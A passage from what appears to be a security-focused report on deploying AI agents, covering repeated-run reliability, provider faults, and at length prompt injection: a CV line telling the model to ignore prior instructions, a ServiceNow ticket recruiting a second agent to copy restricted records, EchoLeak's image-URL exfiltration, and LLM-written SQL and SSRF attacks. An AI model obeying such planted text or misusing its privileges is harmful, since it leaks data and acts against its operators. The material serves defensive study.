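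Li and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also show that steadiness can improve when average success does not. A company can't infer one from the other, so it has to measure both.

### When the average hides the failures

A model's average success rate can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were run again, 18% to 46% of them got a different score, depending on the model. The average barely moved because gains and losses largely cancelled out. In a larger test of Claude Sonnet, 24 of 87 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 passed every time. A customer who needs one of the other 12 might get help one day and not the next, and a manager watching the average would not see the problem.

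Repeating one identical task doesn't show whether an agent can do the same job with different records, which also matters to a company. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (April 2026), Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues tested this at ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage internal IT requests. They used 33 types of job on that platform, such as ordering equipment or filling in a form, each in ten versions with different records and values.

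An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 through a command line completed 78.7% of the individual jobs, but all ten versions of only 40.6% of the job types. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 73.3% and 9.1%. Results were most consistent for equipment orders and forms. No job type that required reading or calculating a displayed figure was completed in all ten versions.

These numbers are not comparable with τ-bench's pass^k, because the versions differ from one another and some may be harder. When Bechard and colleagues repeated the whole set three times with another model, the overall success rate varied by only about one percentage point. Testing with varied records is probably closer to what a company needs, since staff rarely submit the same request repeatedly.

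Contract review can involve a single decision rather than a long series of steps. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) of Fujitsu checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 company guidelines, for a total of 475 decisions, and repeated each decision ten times at temperature zero. They tried four prompts that asked GPT-4.1 to make the whole decision. Across these prompts, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 8.9 points when they counted only the decisions that were right in all ten runs.

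In the researchers' own system, the model answers narrow questions about the contract, and ordinary code applies the company's rule to the answers. The system's accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%.

Consistency is of little use without correctness. A program that always answered "compliant" would have missed every violation, yet it would have scored 86.5% on the same contracts with no variation, well above the prompted model's single-run average of roughly 75%.

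### A proposal for finance

Banks and their regulators have no common way to state what testing an agent has passed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes one. Mike Hsu, the lead author, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

A profile makes a claim about one deployed agent, including its model version, tools, credentials and surroundings. The claim is that the agent works reliably within four stated limits:

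- how much it does without a person
- the setting it works in, such as loan applications from retail customers
- the kinds of action it may and may not take
- the controls around it

For example, a profile might cover a loan agent that collects income and credit records but waits for a person's approval before it writes to any system. The claim would no longer hold if the bank let the agent approve loans.

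Profiles can have different levels of evidence behind them. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running anything. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The bank may have stronger evidence for some of the four limits than for others, and the profile's headline level is the lowest level among them. Each profile sets minimum results the agent must meet, so a good average cannot make up for a critical failure.

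Hsu and colleagues call for repeated runs, with more of them where results vary or mistakes would be serious. They leave the number of runs and the pass mark to each test plan, so two banks could hold Level 2 profiles based on very different amounts of testing. It is still useful to separate tested claims from those that have only been written down, and to give profiles an expiry date. A profile lapses after a set period, or earlier if the bank adds a tool, widens the agent's access or changes the model in a way that could alter tested behaviour. But the bank can act on a model change only if it knows about it.

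### Changes after the test

Companies that use a hosted model request it by name, such as "Claude Sonnet 4". The provider may update the model, send requests to different servers, or introduce a fault while the name in the company's configuration stays the same.

In August and September 2025, three separate faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first appeared on 5 August, when the company's systems began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming feature. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the problem worse, and the share peaked at 16% two days later, according to an unofficial copy of the postmortem. The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. The effects included stray characters and broken code, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains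 recent Claude quality drop* reports.

Some users reported bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. InfoQ (2025) notes that the symptoms also differed between platforms and at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September (*Model output quality*, 2025). If the provider took weeks to find the faults, a customer with a few hundred test cases had little chance of finding them sooner.

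In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for about six weeks that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the model nor its API had changed. ice-ice-bear (2026), in *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, lists the causes as an altered default setting, a fault in how the software stored earlier results, and one line added to the system prompt, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

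Both cases come from Anthropic, which published detailed accounts of them. Other providers' faults may have attracted less attention or gone unexplained, so these cases don't show that Anthropic's service is less stable.

### Version pinning and its limits

Version pinning means requesting one specific release of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer release. It stops a planned upgrade from reaching customers before the company has tested it, but it fixes only the model. The 2025 faults were in the servers and software that ran Claude, so a company that had pinned its version could still have received the bad answers. The 2026 changes were in the products built around the model. Companies that sent requests directly to the model avoided the problem, but those using the products would have had to pin the product version too.

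Pinning is also temporary, because providers retire old models. The company then has to move to a newer one, often on the provider's schedule, and test everything again. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can keep the model and the serving software unchanged for as long as it likes, but it has to pay to operate them. Even then, staff may edit the prompt, the help pages or the tools, and any edit can change the agent's behaviour.

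Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals for this reason. Scheduled tests catch large changes more easily than small ones. Suppose a company sends 100 test requests a day while the provider mishandles 0.8% of all requests at random. The chance that at least one test request is affected on a given day is only 55%, and the answer to that request may still look normal. If the provider mishandled 16% of requests, just 20 test requests would almost certainly include an affected one.

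A gradual decline is harder to detect. To tell a failure rate of 2% from an earlier rate of 1% with reasonable certainty, a company needs about 2,300 test runs before the change and another 2,300 after it. At 50,000 requests a month, that decline would mean 500 more failures each month. Live traffic provides enough cases to detect it within days, but only if somebody notices and records the failures.

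## Why models cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Repeated tests measure how often a model fails on ordinary requests, but they show much less about how it handles text written to make it fail. Such text can work because a language model cannot reliably separate its instructions from the material it is working on.

### How a database keeps commands and values apart

Suppose a web form asks for a customer's surname, and the shop's software pastes whatever the customer types into a database command:

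```sql
SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith';
```

The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. The surname O'Brien breaks this command because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and reads "Brien" as part of the command. This only causes an error message, but an attacker can type an apostrophe followed by text that forms a working command, which is called SQL injection.

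A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the value separately:

```sql
SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?;
```

The database first interprets the command, with the question mark standing for a value it has not yet received. The software then supplies "O'Brien", and the database compares it with the surnames on record. Because the database has already interpreted the command, nothing in the value can become one. This protects only the value, so it does not help if a model wrote the command itself and got it wrong.

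### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved text as one sequence, and nothing in the model guarantees that data won't be treated as instructions. The software usually adds marker tokens to show where each part starts and who supplied it, and training teaches the model to treat the parts differently. But the model processes the markers with the same arithmetic as every other token, and any earlier token can affect the probabilities it computes for the next one, regardless of who wrote it.

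In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C, a technical director there. The essay gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model obeys, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

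In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the company's rules by typing into the chat window. Indirect prompt injection is carried out by an attacker who has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

Ordinary documents are full of orders, so a developer cannot safely delete everything in a CV that is phrased as one. Doing so would remove requests such as "Please do not contact my current employer", which the recruiter would want the system to take into account.

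### The NCSC's objection to the SQL comparison

According to David C, many security professionals with web application experience assume that prompt injection is SQL injection in a new setting. The comparison, which David C considers dangerous, suggests that a complete fix exists and that developers only have to apply it.

A SQL database executes commands and stores or uses values, and engineers could build parameterised queries on that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so it provides no such difference to build on. Developers can try to detect attacks, train models to favour the real instructions, or mark which text is data. Each of these can make attacks succeed less often, but the model still does not enforce the distinction between instructions and data.

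David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Suppose an office print service can read every file, and an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary file asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own access, the employee gets the file. Engineers can fix this by making the service check the employee's access too, because every print request has a known sender. But a model may produce a tool call after reading a system prompt, a question and six emails, and nobody can tell for certain which of them caused it.

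If such a system can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. David C therefore advises companies to put most of their effort into using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. The essay also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

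The argument is strong for current models but less conclusive about future ones, because the lack of an enforced boundary does not determine how often attacks succeed. Training might make successful attacks so rare that some companies could reasonably ignore the risk. David C allows for this possibility, writing only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

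The history of SQL injection is a reason to act early on prompt injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

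### A support ticket that recruited a second agent

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated a confused deputy in Now Assist, a set of AI agents that ServiceNow sells with its platform. Agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel form a team by default. If one agent can't complete a task, the system looks for another agent on the team that can.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that categorises support tickets and one that can read, create and update records. He then logged in as a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, he asked any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it could not do this itself.

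When an administrator later used the first agent on the new ticket, the agent followed the description, and the second agent did the copying. The low-privileged user could open their own ticket and read the restricted text. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and emailed out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

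The platform's access rules stopped the user from opening the restricted ticket directly. They let the agents open it because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, here the administrator. The rules did not depend on who had written the text the agents were acting on. Under Willison and Bista's rule, the agents would have dropped to the ticket author's level of access when they read the ticket, and the copying would have failed. But the administrator would also be unable to use privileged agents for any job that involves reading such a ticket.

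ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from certain default settings. Customers can change those settings, for example to require a person's approval for powerful tools or to put agents with different duties in separate teams.

The vendor's reply is accurate, but it leaves the problem to customers who may not know about it. Costello reports that the software often groups agents into teams without users realising, and that most users and even administrators don't know about the components that pass work between agents. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, so it benefits from publicity about the finding. The AI Agent Index, hosted at MIT, describes the work as risk research, not an incident. It also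 found no published safety evaluations or outside testing of ServiceNow's agents.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Costello's attack required an account on the company's system, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could be exploited with only an email. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

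*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that leaks confidential data through Copilot. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, the retrieval step brings in that email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image. When the chat window displays the answer, it tries to load the image, and the request carries those details to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and the email also includes an instruction not to mention it.

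Microsoft had defences at three points along this route, and the attack got past them all.

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | Detect attempts to instruct Copilot | The email read like a normal business request to the employee |
| Link removal | Strip outside links from answers | The software recognised one way of writing links and missed another |
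| List of approved sites | Stop the chat window loading images from elsewhere | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |

The second and third failures were conventional bugs, which engineers can fix by accounting for every link format and removing a risky service from the approved sites. The first failure is harder to fix because nobody can list every way to word a request.

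Official records of the flaw use the vocabulary that David C warns about. In the advisory reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Microsoft calls the problem "Ai command injection" and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. In its entry in the GCVE vulnerability database, Microsoft assigns the problem to a class of flaws in which software fails to neutralise special elements in its output. This description fits the links and images but not the persuasive wording of the email, which contained nothing that software could neutralise in that sense.

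Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the advisory on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything. EchoLeak shows what an attacker could have done to a widely used product.

Copilot had similar problems before and after. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 that also began with an email but required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records another command-injection flaw that could disclose information, again with a severity of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a further flaw from March 2026,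 with a severity of 7.1. Microsoft issued fixes for both, and neither entry reports exploitation.

### The system prompt as a control

Some companies rely on the system prompt to keep information confidential or to limit what an assistant does. It does neither dependably.

A system prompt is hard to keep secret because it is part of the model's input, and anything in the input can turn up in the output. Researchers were already calling attacks that extract the system prompt "prompt leaking" in 2022, as Reddy and Gujral note. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, includes system prompt leakage in its list of ten leading risks for LLM applications, which CIRCL reproduces.

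A model told to keep its prompt confidential may still reveal it. A filter that searches answers for the prompt's exact wording will miss a paraphrase or translation. The prompt should therefore contain nothing that would cause harm if a customer read it, such as a password or the amount below which refunds go through without a check.

A rule in the prompt is also not binding, although it can have a large effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's safety tests, describes agents working in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software. The scenarios included ambiguous instructions and complex permissions that made mistakes likely. OpenAI ran them with and without a written policy telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

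| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer mistakes without the policy, and adding it improved the results only slightly and did not reduce the rate of data leaks. OpenAI designed these scenarios to cause errors, so everyday rates should be lower. But ordinary code that refused any payment without a recorded approval would have stopped all the unauthorised transactions.

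Anthropic likewise found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. In tests with such a prompt, the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). That rate is good for tone or general conduct, but if a company's spending limit held equally often, about three in every 1,000 attempts to break it would succeed.

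### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, a scheme called an instruction hierarchy. The company's system prompt outranks the user's message, and both outrank text from a web page, file or tool. Developers give the model training inputs in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranking one.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to produce difficult examples. The company reports that in tests of indirect injection against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. OpenAI then trains new models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

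TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures in OpenAI's system card work out to 0.01% and 0.21%, so indirect attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often against the newer model.

Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the source of an instruction does not determine whether the model should follow it. An employee may tell an agent to do whatever a client asks for in an email. The agent must then follow some of the email's instructions and ignore others, such as a request to forward the company's price list to an unknown address. Source labels can also be wrong. If the employee copies text from a web page into the chat window, the text gets the same priority as a message the employee wrote.

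Ranking instructions helps even less when the hostile text contains none. If an invoice falsely states that the finance director has approved it, a model may pay it without disobeying any instruction. Real attacks can combine false statements with instructions. OpenAI published a 2025 example, reported by outside researchers, of an email that mixed hostile requests with routine work items and claimed that the recipient's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve and process employee profiles.

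Messages from other agents need a rank too, as the ServiceNow case suggests. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

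### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers now publish enough figures to show that resistance to injection has improved and depends heavily on the task. The table's February results for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Gray Swan, which tested the OpenAI models, develops automated attacks for evaluating AI systems.

| Model | Test | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
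| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The Anthropic and OpenAI rows are not comparable because the tests used different attacks and tasks. A company choosing what to automate can learn more from the difference between Opus 4.6's results in coding and in a graphical interface. A team that tested only the coding agent could have concluded that injection was no longer a problem.

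Later Claude models have also improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. But in coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, so a model that resists injection may still comply with a malicious user.

Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models in tests with adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Its remaining weakness was again mostly in using graphical interfaces.

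Even a low success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{1000} = 1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

That is a 99% chance. At GPT-6 Astra's internal rate of 0.21%, it would be 88%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, Opus 4.6's first-attempt rate of 17.8% would imply an 86% chance of success within 10 attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The formula can therefore overstate the danger to a single well-protected system. It is more accurate when an attacker can spread attempts across many targets and needs only one success.

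An attacker can also make many attempts with little effort, for example by sending one email to each of 1,000 employees. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. This is sensible, but an attacker may be able to practise on their own subscription to the same product, where the target company would not see the failures.

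OpenAI's rates come from strong attackers in test environments, and TechRepublic cautions that they do not measure the probability of a breach in production. Most of Anthropic's tests of Haiku 5.5 left out the extra safeguards that run in production. A company's risk also depends on whether anyone is trying to attack it and on what the model can access.

### What filters and gateways add

A filter inspects text on its way into or out of a model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Some filters search for known phrases, while others use a second model to judge the text. A gateway is a service that carries all of a company's traffic to its models, which gives the company one place to apply filters, keep logs and limit the number of requests.

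Filters can stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed. Safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which still left the attacker more likely than not to succeed. Filters that block known phrases are the weakest kind because an attacker can keep rewording a request. A filter that uses a model has to read the hostile text, so the text may mislead it too. Attackers have defeated published filters by adapting to them.

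False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose an assistant reads a million messages a month and 20 of them contain attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would catch 18 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Staff reviewing the flagged messages would see about 55 false alarms for each real attack, and two attacks would still get through. A stricter filter might catch those two, but it would also block more legitimate messages.

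David C tells companies to be wary of filters that block known bad content and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. The essay is more positive about marking outside text as data, which can make attacks harder. A gateway's simplest functions may be its most dependable. For example, it can remove every image and outside link from an answer without judging whether the text that produced them was hostile. This would have blocked the route EchoLeak used to get data out of the company, although users would have lost some useful links. Reddy and Gujral propose keeping outside emails apart from internal documents so that a stranger's text can't direct the model's use of confidential files, though the assistant might then miss relevant information in those emails.

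### When the remaining risk is too high

The improvement during 2026 makes some uses much safer, but how safe the model needs to be depends on the damage one successful attack could do. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 hostile messages in a year and 0.2% of them work, so about two succeed. If the assistant sorts product reviews, two reviews end up in the wrong category, which the company could reasonably accept. If it can pay suppliers, the company may make two fraudulent payments. If it can send the whole customer database to an outside address, the first successful attack could expose every customer. In that last case, the company needs ordinary code to restrict what the assistant can send, or it should give the job to something other than a language model.

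## What happens when other software acts on model output

A language model's output depends on everything in its input, which may include text from outside the company. Developers usually check text that customers type into a form, because a stranger wrote it. Model output is easy to treat as internal and trusted, because it comes from a service the company pays for and passes only through the company's own software. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing unchecked output to other systems with giving users indirect access to those systems.

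### From a visitor's question to other people's records

In 2023, a team in Lisbon tested what happens when a model writes database queries for the public. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, built a job site with a chatbot, using LangChain, a toolkit that connects models to databases. A question passes through five steps:

1. A visitor asks for the five best-paid jobs in London.
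2. LangChain puts the question into a longer prompt that lists the database's tables and columns and asks for a SQL query.
3. The model writes the query. LangChain stops it there, because otherwise it would go on to make up the results.
4. LangChain runs the query under the application's own database account (a service account), which can read and change every table.
5. LangChain adds the resulting rows to the prompt, and the model turns them into an answer.

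If the visitor asks for the contents of the users table instead, the same steps return every user's name, email address and phone number. The database allows the query because the service account has permission to read those rows and nothing in the query identifies the visitor. On an ordinary website, a programmer would have written the query in advance and limited it to the visitor's own record, but here the query has that limit only if the model includes it.

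Pedro and colleagues tested LangChain's standard prompt with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and requests to read a table, change a record and delete a table each worked in all 30 runs. They also tested six other models of the time. GPT-4 was the most resistant, but more elaborate messages still got past most of the restrictions it was given.

### A sentence in the prompt and a role in the database

Pedro and colleagues tried to keep a model from changing a database by adding a rule to its prompt. The rule allowed only SELECT queries, which read data, and told the model to answer "REFUSE" to anything else. It stopped a blunt request to ignore the instructions and delete a table, but a longer message that included a made-up record of the deletion succeeding got past it in all 30 runs.

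A database role is a named set of permissions. This command lets the chatbot's role read the table of job advertisements:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON job_postings TO chatbot;
```

If the role has no other permissions, the database rejects any attempt to change or delete a record or to read the users table. It checks every query this way, regardless of what the visitor typed or how the model interpreted it. The sentence in the prompt states nearly the same policy as the role but doesn't enforce it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list similarly advises developers not to use system prompts and other hidden text as the only control over permissions.

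A read-only role does not keep the data it can read confidential. The chatbot may need the users table, for example, so that visitors can check their own details. In a second rule, Pedro and colleagues gave the model the visitor's user number and forbade it to return anyone else's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users, which returned nothing. When the visitor claimed to be user 2, the model returned the address. The application had a record of who had logged in, but it left the model to decide whose data to return, and a visitor could persuade the model to break the rule.

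### Limiting access to rows and documents

Ordinary code can add the missing condition after the model has written its query. Suppose user 5 has logged in and the model asks for every email address in the users table. Pedro and colleagues' software rewrites the query like this:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias;
```

The inner query runs first and returns only user 5's record, so the outer query can't return anyone else's address. In tests on a bookshop application, rewriting took about 2 milliseconds. A second model that inspected query results for hostile text added about 400 milliseconds. The rewriter has to recognise every way a query can refer to a protected table, so a bug in it could expose records.

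PostgreSQL, the database Pedro and colleagues used, can enforce permissions on individual rows, although they describe database permissions as applying only to whole tables. The application passes the logged-in user's identity to the database, which leaves everyone else's rows out of the results. This is usually a better place for the rule than a home-made rewriter, but the model's query must not be able to change the recorded identity, or a visitor could again get data by claiming to be someone else.

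A support assistant may not need to write database queries. The software can fetch the logged-in customer's details and put them in the prompt before the conversation starts, which Pedro and colleagues call preloading. The model then has no database access to misuse. Preloading suits a customer with a few orders, but not an analytics assistant that may need to search millions of rows.

Documents need similar protection. Many assistants search an index made from copies of the company's files, and the copies may not keep the original permissions. Natanzi and Tang point out that users may then retrieve documents they should not see, even if the model is safe.

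The search software should apply the employee's permissions before it selects any text. An instruction to the model not to mention the salary file comes too late, because the file is already in its input. Filtering after the search but before the model reads the results protects the file but can make answers worse. If eight of the ten best matches are forbidden, the model receives only two, even though other permitted documents might have helped. The index also has to reflect changes in permissions, such as when an employee leaves the payroll team.

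According to SC Media, OWASP warns that when several customers share an index, attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when login controls are in place. Separate indexes avoid much of this risk but cost more to run.

### Improper output handling

OWASP uses the term "improper output handling" for failing to check or clean model output before another component uses it. The category covers unsafe use of output, whether or not the output is true. Old software flaws can reappear wherever the output is sent.

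| Destination | Old flaw that returns | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Database | SQL injection | Restricted roles and row-level rules |
| Web page | Cross-site scripting | Output encoding |
| Command shell or code interpreter | Command injection | Sandboxing |
| Package installer | Malicious lookalike packages | List of approved packages |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian revisited these flaws in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026). They argue that the weakness usually already exists in a component that handles untrusted text unsafely, and that the model gives an attacker a way to reach it.

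In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to run a script in another person's browser. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a 2024 demonstration by Johann Rehberger against DeepSeek's chat service. The request contained a scrambled script, the model unscrambled it, and the chat page ran it. The script could read the login data stored in the browser. A filter that searched the request for scripts would have found only meaningless characters. Output encoding converts the symbols in the model's response that mark the start of a script into harmless equivalents, so the browser displays the script as text. Chat windows often need bold type and links, so developers usually allow a short list of safe formatting and encode the rest.

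In 2025, the security company Snyk reported a flaw in software that lets coding assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud service. Instructions hidden in a project file could make the assistant add a second command to a legitimate one, and the software would run both. A developer can prevent this by deciding in advance which program runs and passing the model's text to it only as data.

A code interpreter's purpose is to run whatever the model writes, so the company has to assume that some of the code will be harmful and run it in a sandbox that has no passwords or access to internal systems. A sandbox protects very little if it contains the customer database and has an open internet connection.

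Published advice on databases is less consistent. OWASP's 2025 text recommends parameterised queries for all database operations involving model output. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* advises against running model-written SQL directly. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that parameterised queries are not enough when the model writes the whole query. A support assistant can follow both recommendations by choosing from queries that programmers wrote in advance and supplying only the values. An analytics assistant that must answer new questions can't work this way, so it depends much more on restricted roles and row-level rules.

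Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the current edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August. This was the largest drop of any category, although its scope grew. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the category now covers chat windows that automatically load outside resources (the route EchoLeak used) and terminals that execute control codes hidden in text. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that it also covers insecure code from programming assistants.

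The drop is weak evidence that the problem has become less common, because three quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from 6,639 incidents. Excessive agency, which covers unnecessary permissions, rose from sixth to third. The job site had both problems, because the software ran the query without checking it and the service account could read every table. Someone classifying such a breach could reasonably file it under either heading.

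Records of individual flaws are also inconsistent. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links improper output handling to older weaknesses, including failure to encode output. MITRE has a newer catalogue entry specifically for failing to validate generative AI output, *CWE-1426*, but discourages using it to label real vulnerabilities. A search for CWE-1426 will therefore miss some cases.

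### Tests on newer models

Models have become harder to misuse since 2023. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models and failed, although they did not try to improve the attacks. In their main experiment in April 2026, they gave an assistant on a mock concert-ticket site a tool that could fetch any web address.

The site's administrative pages accepted requests only from the machine that ran the site. Visitors could not reach them directly, but the assistant could because it ran on that machine. Tricking a server into making requests on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery. In four scenarios, the researchers made direct requests, such as asking the assistant for user records or telling it to delete a user. In a fifth, they hid instructions in a concert review that the assistant would read when someone else asked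 about the event. They tested each model ten times per scenario.

| Model | Direct requests | Planted review, no rules in prompt | Planted review, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
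| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The direct requests in the table had no rules to overcome. When the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others, every direct request failed. The planted review worked on Llama even more often than before. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the same rules protected one model and made another more vulnerable. However, the planted text for this test also included a fake notice that the permitted list had changed, and this stronger wording, rather than the rules, could explain the increase on Llama.

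The zero success rates also warrant some caution, because all ten trials in a scenario took place within one conversation and an early refusal may have made later ones more likely. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the requests continued. Even if the trials had been independent, ten failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

All seven models ran inside the same unsafe application, so a company that switched from GPT-5.2 to a cheaper model could have exposed its administrative pages without changing any code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a repair that does not depend on the choice of model. The model would supply the name of an event, and the application would check the name and build the web address itself. The administrative pages should also require a login, even for requests from the same machine.

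### Invented package names

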